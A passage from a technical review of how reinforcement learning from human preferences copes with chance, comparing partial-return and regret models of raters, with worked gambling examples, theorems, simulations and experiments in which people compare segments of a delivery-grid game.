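The simplest way to use A* is to take the action with the highest A* in each state. Acting greedily like this is optimal by definition and requires no planning. Planning with A* as the reward leads to the same policies. The highest reward available in every state is zero, so no policy can collect more than zero in total, and always taking a best action collects exactly zero. Under this reward, V* is therefore zero everywhere and the Q* of each action is its immediate reward, so an agent that maximises total reward picks the same actions as a greedy one.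 This holds for any discount factor, because the discount only multiplies future values of zero.

Mistaking the learned advantage for a reward can even speed up training, because the advantage penalises a bad move immediately, whereas the true reward might not reflect the harm until many steps later. Knox and colleagues tested this in 100 gridworlds, small tasks in which an agent moves between squares. A standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantage than with the true reward. The researchers suggest this may explain why the partial-return assumption has worked so well in practice even though it describes human answers poorly.

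These guarantees require the best action in every state to have a learned value of exactly zero, and the data may not ensure this. Adding the same constant to every step changes no comparison between segments of equal length, so the labels do not determine the constant. In a task that can end early, the constant can affect whether the agent tries to finish. The agent will avoid finishing if it can follow a loop with a positive total, and will try to finish if every loop has a negative total, whether or not it should. Planning with the learned function and using it greedily gave different results in 75 of 1,080 runs in small gridworlds. In 73 of those 75, the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better. Training on segments that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward after it, brought the learned values closer to zero but did not remove the problem.

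Chatbot training often resembles greedy use. The reward model scores an answer without taking the user's reply as input, and training treats each turn as a separate task. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a good answer should also improve the rest of the conversation. But if raters judge decisions, the score is an advantage that already includes those later effects, so maximising it turn by turn is correct.

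### Why it fails when the odds change

The luck term shows exactly what goes wrong. Rearranging the identity from the first section gives, for a single step,

A*(s, a) = r + V*(s′) − V*(s) − luck term

To get from the true reward to the advantage, one adds the change in V* and then subtracts the luck. In the safe-or-risky task at even odds, V* of the starting state is 0.5, and the two operations look like this:

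| Segment | True reward | After adding the change in V* | Luck term | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and win | 11 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Gamble and lose | −10 | −10.5 | −10.5 | 0 |
| Play safe | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Adding the change in V* is a form of potential shaping, which adds a function of the next state and subtracts the same function of the current state. Shaping never changes the best policy, whatever the transition probabilities, as long as the reward can depend on the next state. In the middle column, at a 10% chance of winning, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 10.5 − 0.9 × 10.5 = −8.4 and the safe action is worth −0.5, which gives the correct difference of −7.9.

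Subtracting the luck ties the reward to the old odds. It replaces 10.5 and −10.5 with their average, which is zero only if a win and a loss are equally likely. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. The best policies stay the same under the transition probabilities used to compute that average. Under other probabilities the average changes, and the old and new rewards can have different best policies.

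In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) saw this failure in experiments. They learned rewards from expert demonstrations, not comparisons, but a reward that depended on both state and action was again a form of the advantage, which they call "heavily entangled" with the environment. In one test, they learned a reward in a task with 16 states, 4 actions and random transition probabilities, then drew new probabilities. An agent trained on the state-and-action reward did barely better than one acting at random, while a reward that depended only on the state led to the best policy. In another test, they moved a gap in a maze wall from one side to the other, and the agent trained on the state-and-action reward kept following the old path, which was now blocked.

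The maze involves no chance, so an advantage can transfer badly for other reasons too. A reward for a state and an action can also include the value of the state that the action used to lead to, and that value is wrong once the action leads somewhere else. Fu and colleagues recommend learning a reward for states alone. In the safe-or-risky task, this would mean separate rewards for the winning, losing and safe end states, but a rater who judges only the decision provides no information for telling the winning and losing states apart.

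### Assuming regret instead

Switching the algorithm to the regret model only partly solves the changed-odds problem. The algorithm would then interpret the decision-judging rater's answers correctly, but at even odds those answers depend only on the average of the win and the loss. Rewards of 11 and −10 average 0.5, as do rewards of 1 and 0. At a 10% chance of winning, the first pair makes the gamble worth −7.9 and the second makes it worth 0.1. Knox and colleagues give better generalisation to new transition probabilities as a reason to learn a true reward function, but the algorithm can recover the relevant part of that function only if the data separates the reward for winning from the reward for losing. Noisy judgments of the same gamble at a second set of odds would provide a second, differently weighted average, which is enough to solve for both rewards.

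The regret model is also not a safe default when nobody knows how the raters judge. It gives a win and a loss the same score, so in a one-step gamble it has only one difference to fit, like a reward that depends on the state and the action. If a noiseless rater judges outcomes, that difference is again log(p/(1 − p)), and the algorithm again recommends the gamble worth −9.1.

For a one-step gamble, the combinations work out as follows.

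| The rater judges | The algorithm assumes | Choice at the odds the rater saw | Choice after the odds change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Partial return, with the outcome as an input | Right with enough noisy labels; can be wrong with noiseless ones | Recalculated, with the same limits |
| The outcome | Partial return, with only state and action as inputs | Can be wrong, however much data there is | Same as before |
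| The outcome | Regret | Can be wrong, however much data there is | Not determined |
| The decision | Partial return | Right | Same as before, so it can be wrong |
| The decision | Regret | Right | Not determined, unless the rater also judged other odds |

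## Theory: ways to separate decisions from luck

If raters judge each action by its expected value rather than its outcome, luck does not affect their labels. The regret model assumes that raters do this, and Knox and colleagues prove that labels from such raters always identify the best policies, with or without noise. The other remedies require less of the rater, but they leave some luck in the labels or need many more labels.

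### Why regret labels are enough

Theorem 3.1 of their paper applies to any rater who picks the segment with the lower regret more than half the time and picks each equally often when the regrets are equal. The four-step proof assumes unlimited labels on every pair of segments of some fixed length.

1. No segment has a regret below zero, and a segment has a regret of exactly zero only if it consists of best actions. At least one such segment starts in every state, because the agent could follow a best policy from there.
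2. The rater's choices therefore put these segments, and no others, in joint first place.
3. A reward function with the lowest possible loss predicts the same choice probabilities as the true one for every pair, so it puts the same segments in joint first place.
4. By step 1, those segments are also the ones that consist of best actions under the fitted reward function. The two reward functions agree on the best actions in every state, so they have the same best policies.

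In the safe-or-risky task, one noiseless comparison between a gamble and the safe action is therefore enough to tell an r_win of 11 from an r_win of 9, however the gamble turned out. With noisy labels, the rater picks the gamble 62% of the time when r_win is 11 and 38% when it is 9. The majority label from about 65 comparisons then has a 98% chance of being right. A rater with the same noise who judges by partial return would need about 300,000 comparisons of each pair.

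The regret rater needs so few comparisons because they have already worked out whether to gamble. If they believe that the chance of winning is 45% instead of 50%, they value the gamble at 0.45 × 11 − 0.55 × 10 = −0.55, and if they answer without noise, every label favours playing safe. An outcome-judging rater with the same false belief would still give correct labels. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise good and bad decisions, and that this is less true of raters with less expertise. They compare it to the common assumption in imitation learning that human demonstrations are close to optimal.

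As the previous section explained, regret labels collected at one set of odds also give little information about what to do at another. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for any data that depends on the reward only through Q*. For any choice of average rewards for the actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and has those averages in the new environment.

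### Learning a policy without a reward function

Fitting the regret model directly is awkward because V* and Q* change every time the algorithm adjusts the rewards. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier algorithms approximated these values in ways that had only worked in simple gridworlds. Its method skips the reward function and fits a policy to the labels.

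It relies on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a bonus for acting unpredictably, weighted by a number α. The best policy π* then satisfies

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

where A* is the optimal advantage, the regret of one step with the sign reversed. A segment's score can therefore be α times the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to its actions. The algorithm puts this score into the logistic formula and adjusts the policy until it predicts the labels as well as possible. A next state enters the score only as the place where the agent chooses its next action, so a lucky transition earns no credit of its own. The method recovers the best policy from unlimited noisy regret labels, and it needs no knowledge of the transition probabilities.

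In the safe-or-risky task with r_win = 11, the rater's 62% corresponds to a score difference of 0.5. With α = 0.1, the log-probabilities differ by 5, so the fitted policy gambles 99.3% of the time. The probabilities of all actions must sum to 1, so the algorithm can't add a constant to every score. Such a constant caused trouble when an agent used a learned advantage as a reward.

The guarantee depends on the rater judging decisions rather than outcomes. The gamble from the previous section wins 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 100 otherwise. If a noiseless rater judges its outcomes and α is 1, the fitted policy gambles with probability 0.9, the same as the probability of winning. The method also produces no reward function, so the developer has nothing to recalculate when the odds change. With limited data, many policies fit the labels equally well, including some that favour actions the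 rater never saw. Hejna and colleagues handle this by giving less weight to the rejected segment, which favours policies that stay close to the data. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a variant that measures each action's probability relative to a reference policy.

Contrastive preference learning beat a method that fits a partial-return reward on five of six simulated robot tasks. The labels came from regret estimated with a fully trained agent, so this result shows that the method works if raters judge decisions, but not whether human raters do so. With a few hundred human labels on four datasets of simulated walking and hopping, the method did clearly best on one dataset and clearly worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels for the dataset where it did worst did not follow regret, because one person had made them using rules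 planned in advance.

### Adding the value of the final state

Knox and colleagues build their definition of regret from a simpler one for tasks without chance, which they call deterministic regret:

deterministic regret = V*(s₀) − [R + V*(sₙ)]

Deterministic regret is the change in expected return with its sign reversed. Adding the luck term of every step gives regret. Without the luck terms, the first step of the proof above fails. At r_win = 11, the deterministic regret is 10.5 for a losing gamble, 0.5 for the safe action and −10.5 for a winning gamble. A best action can therefore rank last if it is unlucky, and a lucky action can have negative regret.

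Scores that add an end value to the partial return have the same limitation. If the end value is V*, rearranging the identity from the first section gives

R + V*(sₙ) = V*(s₀) − regret + the sum of the luck terms

The end value replaces whatever happens after the clip with an average, so later luck has no effect. Luck during the clip still has an effect, and so does luck before it, because an agent that happened to start the clip in a good position has a higher V*(s₀).

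| Score | Luck before the clip | Luck during the clip | What the rater has to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Counts if it pays off within the clip | Counts if it pays off within the clip | Nothing beyond the clip |
| Bootstrapped return | Counts | Counts | The value of the last state, correctly or not |
| SP3O's score | Counts | Counts, except in the last step | The value of the last action under the policy shown |
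| Change in expected return | Does not count | Counts | The best policy's value in the first and last states |
| Regret | Does not count | Does not count | The best policy's value for every state and action shown |

Even so, an end value can stop luck from distorting the learned reward. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with two actions available in the same state, with rewards of 0 and 0.5. In one pair of clips, the first action leads to a state that the rater values at 1, and the second leads to a state valued at −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so the rater usually picks the action with the lower reward. If the data contains enough pairs like this, an algorithm that assumes partial return ranks the two actions wrongly. An algorithm that also fits a value for each end state can attribute the preference to where the clips ended.

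Their Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which the fitted reward can be trusted. It assumes that some reward function describes the rater's preferences between distributions over endless futures, and that the rater prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. A technical condition also requires the effect of a clip on the imagined future to fade eventually. Under these assumptions, some combination of a reward function and end values reproduces all the rater's choices, and in every such combination the reward function ranks distributions over futures as the rater would. This holds even if the future the rater imagines is quite wrong about the environment.

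This holds even for noiseless labels. It is consistent with the safe-or-risky counterexample because the theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including sequences that could never occur. A rater could then judge a made-up clip that contains both a win and a loss, which no real one-shot gamble could produce. That judgment would reveal whether the gamble is worth taking, just as repeated gambles would. Marklund and Van Roy explain that mixing outcomes over time can substitute for mixing them by probability.

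In a test on a 5 × 5 grid with three-step clips and noisy labels, the method needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error in the learned reward to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number was similar whether the simulated rater understood the grid or wrongly believed that its edges wrapped around. Larger end values slowed learning considerably. Comparing only clips that ended in the same state sped it up, because the end values cancelled. The bootstrapped model also works for raters who judge by partial return, since the algorithm can learn end values of zero.

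### SP3O: averaging luck after measuring the difference

SP3O, the method of Assmus and colleagues, uses the rater's rough estimate of how the current policy will continue. It asks the rater to compare each pair of segments many times, 50 in the robot simulations, and converts the share of answers favouring each segment into an estimated difference in score. It then makes the actions in the better segment more likely, in proportion to that difference. Luck adds an amount that averages zero, so its effects cancel over many pairs.

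The order of these operations matters. For the gamble that wins 1 or loses 100, the difference from the safe action is 1 in pairs with a win and −100 in pairs with a loss, and the average over all pairs is the correct value, −9.1. The state-and-action reward in the previous section effectively pooled the answers before converting them, which gave +0.65 for the same noisy rater.

Fifty answers are too few to measure a difference of 100, though, because all fifty would be against the loss, and unanimous answers imply an infinite difference. If the algorithm counts them as 49 out of 50 instead, the estimate is −3.9. The average is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3.9, or about +0.5, so the agent gambles. Raters with ten times as much noise would give estimates of about 0.1 and −3.9, and the average would correctly be negative. Assmus and colleagues gave their simulated raters this much noise in two of the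 three robot environments.

The length of the segments sets a balance between luck and the rater's errors. In SP3O a segment ends with an action, and the rater estimates the value of that action before its result is known. A segment of one action therefore contains no luck from its own transition, but its score is only as good as the rater's estimate. In a longer segment, actual rewards replace part of the estimate. Assmus and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most

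[1 / (1 − γ)] × √(L log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

where L is the segment length, N is the total number of steps the rater watches, ν is the largest error in the rater's end value and γ is the discount factor. Take γ = 0.99, ν = 20, rewards between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence. If the rater watches 10,000 steps, the bound is lowest, at 21.9, for segments of a single action. With 100,000 steps, it is lowest at a length of about 230, where it is 11.2. In their simulations, too, the best length grew with the number of steps watched.

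A second theorem shows that segments give the correct direction for improving the policy in any environment, stochastic or not, as long as they come from the current policy, so raters have to keep answering throughout training. The robot simulations did not test a rater who averages over possible futures, because the simulated raters used the rewards that actually followed each segment as its end value.

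### Showing the rater many outcomes

A rater who judges by regret has to imagine the other ways a gamble could have gone. A developer could instead show the rater other outcomes by running the same action or policy n times and asking the rater to compare whole sets of runs. If luck in one run has a standard deviation of σ, the average luck over n independent runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n, while the difference in expected value between the options stays the same.

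For the gamble worth −9.1, σ is 30.3. The table shows how often a noiseless rater prefers the average of n gambles to the safe action. For these values of n, the rater prefers the average only if none of the gambles lost.

| Runs in each set | Standard deviation of the average | Gamble preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.3 | 90% |
| 5 | 13.6 | 59% |
| 7 | 11.5 | 48% |
| 20 | 6.8 | 12% |
| 50 | 4.3 | 0.5% |

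Once each set has seven runs, the gamble wins less than half of the comparisons, and even a reward that depends only on the state and the action ranks it below playing safe. If a rare outcome with probability p decides whether the gamble is worth taking, each set needs about 0.7/p runs. The lottery ticket that costs 2 and pays 10,000 with probability 0.001 would need sets of 693 tickets, and a disaster that happens once in a million runs would need sets of about 700,000 runs.

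Close decisions pose a different problem because the options' average rewards differ by much less than the standard deviation of the outcome, σ. In the safe-or-risky task with r_win = 11, the gamble is worth only 0.5 more on average than playing safe, while σ is 10.5. A single comparison would have to include about 1,800 gambles to have a 98% chance of being right. But with sets of two gambles, a noiseless rater prefers the gamble 75% of the time if r_win is 11 and 25% of the time if it is 9, so a modest number of comparisons is enough to tell the two cases apart, even though some individual labels are wrong.

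A developer who knows the probabilities could state them and have the rater choose between lotteries directly. Skalse and colleagues proved that such choices reveal the relative sizes of rewards as well as their order if the rater goes by expected return, but people often don't. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulated raters who follow cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people give losses more weight than equal gains and give rare events more weight than their probability warrants. With the standard parameters they used, a rater would turn down an even chance of winning r_win or losing 10 unless r_win was more than about 25. An algorithm that assumes the rater goes by expected return would therefore underestimate how good the win is or overestimate how bad the loss is.

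In their experiment, a simulated robot moved among pedestrians, and each of its possible actions came with 50 simulated outcomes. When the raters followed prospect theory, an algorithm that fitted the risk parameters along with the reward made better choices than one that assumed expected values. When the raters judged by expected values, the simpler algorithm did better. The raters were all artificial, and 50 outcomes are too few to capture rare accidents reliably, since a collision with a probability of 1% would be missing from about 60% of such sets.

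### When the partial-return model is right

None of these remedies is necessary if raters answer according to the logistic function of summed reward and the learned reward can depend on the outcome. Chance then determines which segments appear in the data, and how often, but not how the rater compares any two of them. The true reward function gives the correct probability for every pair, so no other function can have a lower expected loss, even if lucky segments are heavily over-represented. An agent that knows the transition probabilities can then work out whether to gamble.

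Recent theory covers agents that have to learn those probabilities as well. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with H steps and unknown, possibly stochastic transitions. The agent repeatedly compares its own behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy, and a rater gives noisy labels based on the total reward. They prove that an algorithm can get within ε of the best expected return using a number of comparisons proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

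C d H³ / ε²

Here d measures how complicated the candidate reward and value functions are, and C measures how widely the agent's possible policies differ in the states they reach and the actions they take. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of comparisons, and doubling the task's length multiplies it by eight.

The guarantee requires the candidate functions to include good approximations of the true reward and of Q*. They must also be able to represent the result of applying a Bellman backup to any candidate value function. Because the reward depends on the state and the action, a gamble must leave the agent in a distinct winning or losing state with at least one step remaining. The formula also omits a constant that depends on how sharply the rater distinguishes between totals. This constant can matter a great deal when the stakes are high relative to the noise and nearly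 all the answers agree.

Chance makes learning harder even when the model is correct. In a deterministic task, each reward equals Q* of the action minus V* of the next state, so the algorithm can fit Q* to the total rewards and needs no separate reward function. In a stochastic task, the two sides of that equation differ by the luck term. For this case, Chen and colleagues propose an algorithm that fits the reward and the values together, which requires a harder optimisation and the extra condition about calculating backwards. They show that fitting the reward first and then planning with it can leave the agent stuck, in the worst case forever, in a part of the task where it learns nothing useful.

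Judging only totals can also greatly increase the number of attempts an agent needs. The same paper describes a family of two-step tasks in which this number grows with d² if the agent sees the reward of each step, but exponentially with d if it sees only the total. Learning from comparisons also takes exponentially many attempts in these tasks, because a comparison carries less information than the totals themselves.

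These guarantees assume that the labels follow the model exactly. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting several sources of labels depart from the model, provided that the departures stay within a total budget. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on regret, the reward that the agent loses while it learns. Both bounds grow in the same way with the numbers of attempts and sources and with the budget, so no algorithm could do much better. Occasional lapses by a rater may fit within a small budget. But a rater who judges decisions instead of outcomes departs from the partial-return model in almost every comparison that involves a gamble, so the budget would have to grow with the data.

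## Simulations with artificial raters

The theorems assume unlimited comparisons. Knox and colleagues tested how well learning works with a few thousand by running simulations in which a program labelled the segments. They set the true rewards themselves, so they could measure exactly how good each resulting policy was.

### A safe exit and a risky one

An agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid and gets a reward of −1 for every step that doesn't end the task. One square is a safe exit with a reward of 50. One, two or seven other squares are risky exits, which give r_win half the time and r_lose the other half. Knox and colleagues chose four pairs of values for r_win and r_lose and tested ten random grids with each pair.

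For every grid, the simulations used 3,000 pairs of three-step segments with random starting squares and random actions. The artificial rater judged each pair by partial return or by regret, with or without logistic noise. An algorithm that assumed the same score as the rater then fitted a reward function, always using the logistic formula, and planned with that function. A policy counts as near-optimal if it gets more than 90% of the way from the return of random movement to the best possible return. The table gives the number of grids where the resulting policy was near-optimal.

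| | r_win 1, r_lose −50 | r_win 1,000, r_lose −50 | r_win 100, r_lose −1 | r_win 100, r_lose −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of a risky exit | −24.5 | 475 | 49.5 | −450 |
| Regret, noiseless | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Regret, noisy | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Partial return, noiseless | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Partial return, noisy | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

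With payoffs of 1 and −50, both are worse than the safe exit, so ranking the outcomes is enough to show that the agent should avoid the gamble. With payoffs of 100 and −1, the gamble is worth 49.5 on average and the safe exit 50, a difference smaller than the penalty for one step. The best policy is roughly to walk to the nearest exit, and an agent that always used the safe one would lose only a few points, so this condition barely tests the choice between them.

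The other two conditions do test it, and a noiseless rater who judges by partial return gives the same labels in both. A three-step segment has ten possible outcomes. The agent can win, lose or reach the safe exit, each on the first, second or third step, or it can fail to exit. In both conditions the rater ranks wins highest, then safe exits, then no exit, then losses, and ranks an earlier exit above a later one of the same kind. But the agent should gamble in one condition and play safe in the other, so no single reward function can be right in both.

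The noiseless labels probably led to failure in both conditions because of the penalty for walking, even though an agent that wrongly gambles in one condition should be right to gamble in the other. By the result of Soudry and colleagues, the fitted rewards approach the proportions that maximize the smallest lead, which here spaces the ten results evenly. If the penalty for a step is 1, a win is worth 3, the safe exit 0 and a loss −4. The gamble then averages −0.5, which is below the safe exit by only half the penalty for a step, so the agent goes to whichever exit is nearer. It gambles from some squares and plays safe from others, which is a serious mistake under either pair of payoffs. Longer segments would not help, because with n steps a win is worth n and a loss −(n + 1), so the average is still −0.5.

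Noisy labels, unlike noiseless ones, let the fit recover the penalty for each step. The rater chooses a later exit over an earlier one of the same kind 27% of the time when they are one step apart, which implies a penalty of about 1. The four kinds of result differ by at least 47, so the rater would put two of them in the wrong order about once in 10²⁰ comparisons. The fit therefore separates neighbouring kinds by a large amount M that depends mainly on when training stops. Relative to no exit, the safe exit is worth about M, a win 2M and a loss −M. The gamble averages M/2, far enough below M that a few extra steps don't matter, so the agent always heads for the safe exit. This is the right choice when a loss is worth −1,000 and the wrong one when a win is worth 1,000, as in the table. The noisy labels contained no more information about the size of the stakes than the noiseless ones, so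 the agent was right in one of the two conditions by chance.

The paper reports only the success rates, and its optimiser may not approach exactly these proportions. But the same calculation predicts success with payoffs of 1 and −50 and with payoffs of 100 and −1, with or without noise.

Regret labels led to near-optimal policies everywhere because the artificial rater computed them from V* and Q*, which already encode which exit is better. Each algorithm also learned from labels that fitted its own assumption. The simulation therefore measures how much information each kind of label carries but provides no evidence about which kind people give.

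### One model labels and the other learns

Knox and colleagues also trained each model on labels generated by the other. They used 100 deterministic delivery grids of various sizes. When each model learned from its own labels, regret led to near-optimal policies in 51 grids with three comparisons and in 96 with 3,000. Partial return did so in 41 and 91 grids, respectively.

Each algorithm did best when the labels came from the preference model it assumed. Assuming partial return when the rater judged by regret did less harm than assuming regret when the rater judged by partial return. Knox and colleagues suggest that learning with the regret model may be more sensitive to raters who don't follow that model. They find this result informative but not worrying, since their human raters did not seem to judge by partial return.

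The mismatch is less harmful when the algorithm treats the optimal advantage as a reward, which often still leads to the best policy. For the other mismatch, Marklund and Van Roy construct a task in which a rater judges single steps by partial return, the algorithm assumes regret, and the learned reward is misaligned. To see how this can happen, suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while another gives no immediate reward but leads to a reward of 10. A rater who judges by partial return favours the first action, and an algorithm that assumes regret then ranks it as the better decision.

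The crossed grids were deterministic, so luck did not affect these results. Tung and colleagues crossed raters and learners in a stochastic task, but their artificial raters compared whole distributions of outcomes and differed only in their attitude to risk.

### Policies that imitate lucky runs

Luck causes a similar failure in algorithms that don't use comparisons. A return-conditioned policy, such as Decision Transformer, learns from recorded runs to predict the agent's action from the state and the total reward that followed. A developer then specifies a high total and the agent takes the predicted action, so the policy in effect imitates the runs that turned out well.

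Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed the problem with a task of three actions. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, and one of these pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The recorded runs choose all three equally often. Among the runs that ended with exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third won that gamble. A policy that asks for a return of 1 copies these proportions and earns

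⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17

on average. More data would only estimate the proportions more precisely. The losing gambles are missing from the runs that the policy imitates, much as the size of a loss is missing from a count of how often a gamble beats the safe action.

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, removes luck from the target before training the policy. One neural network sorts the runs into clusters, and another predicts each next state. Training penalises the clusters if they improve this prediction, because a cluster of lucky runs would reveal chance outcomes. ESPER then replaces each run's return with the average for its cluster. In the gambling task, a cluster could contain all the runs that took the same action, whether they won or lost. They prove that a policy trained this way can reliably achieve a target only if knowing that a run met the target does not help predict the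 next state, given everything that happened before it.

The experiments compared return conditioning and ESPER with conservative Q-learning, which estimates expected values. The tasks were the gambling task, Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes fails to block the rightmost column, and a short version of the sliding puzzle 2048. The best possible average return is 1 in each task.

| Task | Return conditioning | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
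|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

With a simpler network, return conditioning scored only 0.24 at Connect Four, while ESPER still scored 0.99. In the game 2048, return conditioning did no better with all five million frames than with 5% of the data. But ESPER needs a good model of how the environment behaves, and its two competing networks can be hard to train.

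*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains more generally that asking for a high return selects actions with a high upper tail of returns, when the aim is a high average. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that this problem comes from how the developer defines success. If success is a yes-or-no result and the true aim is to make it as likely as possible, imitating the successful runs exactly can never make a policy worse, even in a stochastic environment. The problem arises when the developer counts every return above some threshold as a success.

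Russo illustrates this with 100 slot-machine arms that pay between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. The other averages 0.9 and rarely pays much more or less. A success threshold of 0.8 works well, because the good arm exceeds it 92% of the time and a typical volatile arm about 30%. But the good arm exceeds 0.99 only about 1.5% of the time, compared with 6% for the volatile one, so imitating successes at that threshold makes the agent pull the good arm less often. The harm is small in this example, since choosing arms at random earns only 0.504 on average and no arm averages less than 0.5.

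Russo's alternative rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and makes each run a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. Consider the earlier gamble, which wins 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 100 otherwise. If success means a return above 0, only gambles succeed, so a policy that imitates successes always gambles. With rescaled returns, the gamble succeeds 90% of the time and the safe action 99%. A policy that gambled half the time would then gamble 47.6% of the time after one round of imitation. This is an improvement, but reducing the figure to below 1% would take about 50 rounds.

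### Luck during training

Chance can also mislead an agent whose reward function is correct. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026) examines a method that chooses which attempts an agent should learn from. It favours attempts in which a rarely taken action went better than expected, since these might be discoveries. Suppose one slot-machine arm always pays 1 and another pays 50 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The second arm averages only 0.5, but a jackpot can look like a discovery. The method multiplies the difference between the actual and expected reward by the logarithm of one over the action's probability. This factor is 4.6 if the agent pulls the arm once in 100 attempts and 9.2 if once in 10,000, so each jackpot gets more weight as the agent learns to avoid the arm. In a simulation with images of handwritten digits, the researchers added noise to the reward for one action.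 The method beat ordinary training while the noise was small, but its performance collapsed as the noise's standard deviation approached 1, whereas ordinary training got worse gradually.

Another approach is to give the compared attempts the same luck. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, trained a language-model agent to handle customer requests with software tools that failed at random. Training compares several attempts at the same request, and in the paired version all attempts face the same schedule of failures. If the schedule accounts for half of the variance in reward, pairing halves the variance of the difference between two attempts. Sakib also proves that pairing does not necessarily make training more stable. In one example with random grading errors, pairing reduced the variance of the differences by 9% but more than doubled the variance of the policy updates.

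With tool failures, pairing raised the final success rate by an average of 5.1 percentage points and helped in all three pairs of training runs, but it missed Sakib's preregistered target for learning speed. With random grading errors, pairing barely changed learning speed. A developer could use the same idea when collecting comparisons, for instance by showing raters two delivery routes under the same traffic. It would not help a rater compare a gamble with a sure thing, because they have no luck in common.

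## Experiments in which people compare segments

To find out which score people use, researchers have taught them the rewards of a small task, asked them to compare segments, and checked which score best predicts their answers. The learning algorithm receives only the answers, as it would in a real application.

### The delivery grid

Knox and colleagues used a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep costs 50, and either one ends the game. Every other move costs 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin on the square adds 1 and a roadblock takes away 1. The subjects learned these amounts in dollars and drove the van on practice maps. They then saw 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell" for each pair.

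The researchers collected answers from 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and kept those of 50. They dropped 58 people for poor scores on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 who had at least once preferred a van that hit a sheep to one that did not. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 preferences.

The researchers then used each model to predict people's answers from the true rewards. For partial return and regret, they fitted only the overall scale. They also tried a weighted mix with three fitted weights. The last column of the table converts the cross-entropy loss into roughly the typical probability that the model gave to the answer a person chose.

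| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Weighted mix | 0.548 | 58% |

None of the models predicted individual answers well, but the regret model did better than the partial return model. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, did not improve any model's fit. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the van whose prospects had improved more.

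The weighted mix gives each of the three parts of the change in expected return its own weight. The fitted weights, with the largest set to 1, were as follows.

| | Value of first state | Partial return | Value of last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-return model | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Change in expected return | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the money it had collected, but they adjusted only half as much as they should have for where it had started. A van that happened to start near the destination therefore got some credit for its starting position.

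The regret model also learned better rewards from small amounts of this data. With between 18 and 91 comparisons, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model, and with 181 or more, both models always did. The researchers had run a second round of comparisons purely to improve the partial-return model's performance. Without that round, that model always led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

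The study is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside the clip, but it does not show whether they prefer a sound decision to a lucky one. Every move in the grid had a certain result, so regret and the change in expected return ranked all segments in the same order. A rater who looked only at how much money the van had made and how much its prospects had changed since the start would therefore give the same answers as one who examined every turn.

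### A grid with random tunnels

In the 2026 version of their paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues separated the two scores by adding tunnels to the delivery game. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of one of the others, each equally likely, and there is no penalty for the trip. On their map, the best move was to enter either of the two leftmost tunnels, which were far from the destination, because the van would probably come out closer. Entering either of the two rightmost tunnels was a mistake because the van was already close.

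Suppose a tunnel has three exits, worth 46, 42 and 32 to a van that drives well from there, and entering is worth 40 on average. One van enters, and another takes the best alternative, worth 38. A rater who judges by regret always prefers the van that enters. A rater who judges by the change in expected return prefers it only if it comes out at one of the two better exits. The comparisons that distinguish the two raters are those in which a good decision to enter turned out badly or a bad one turned out well.

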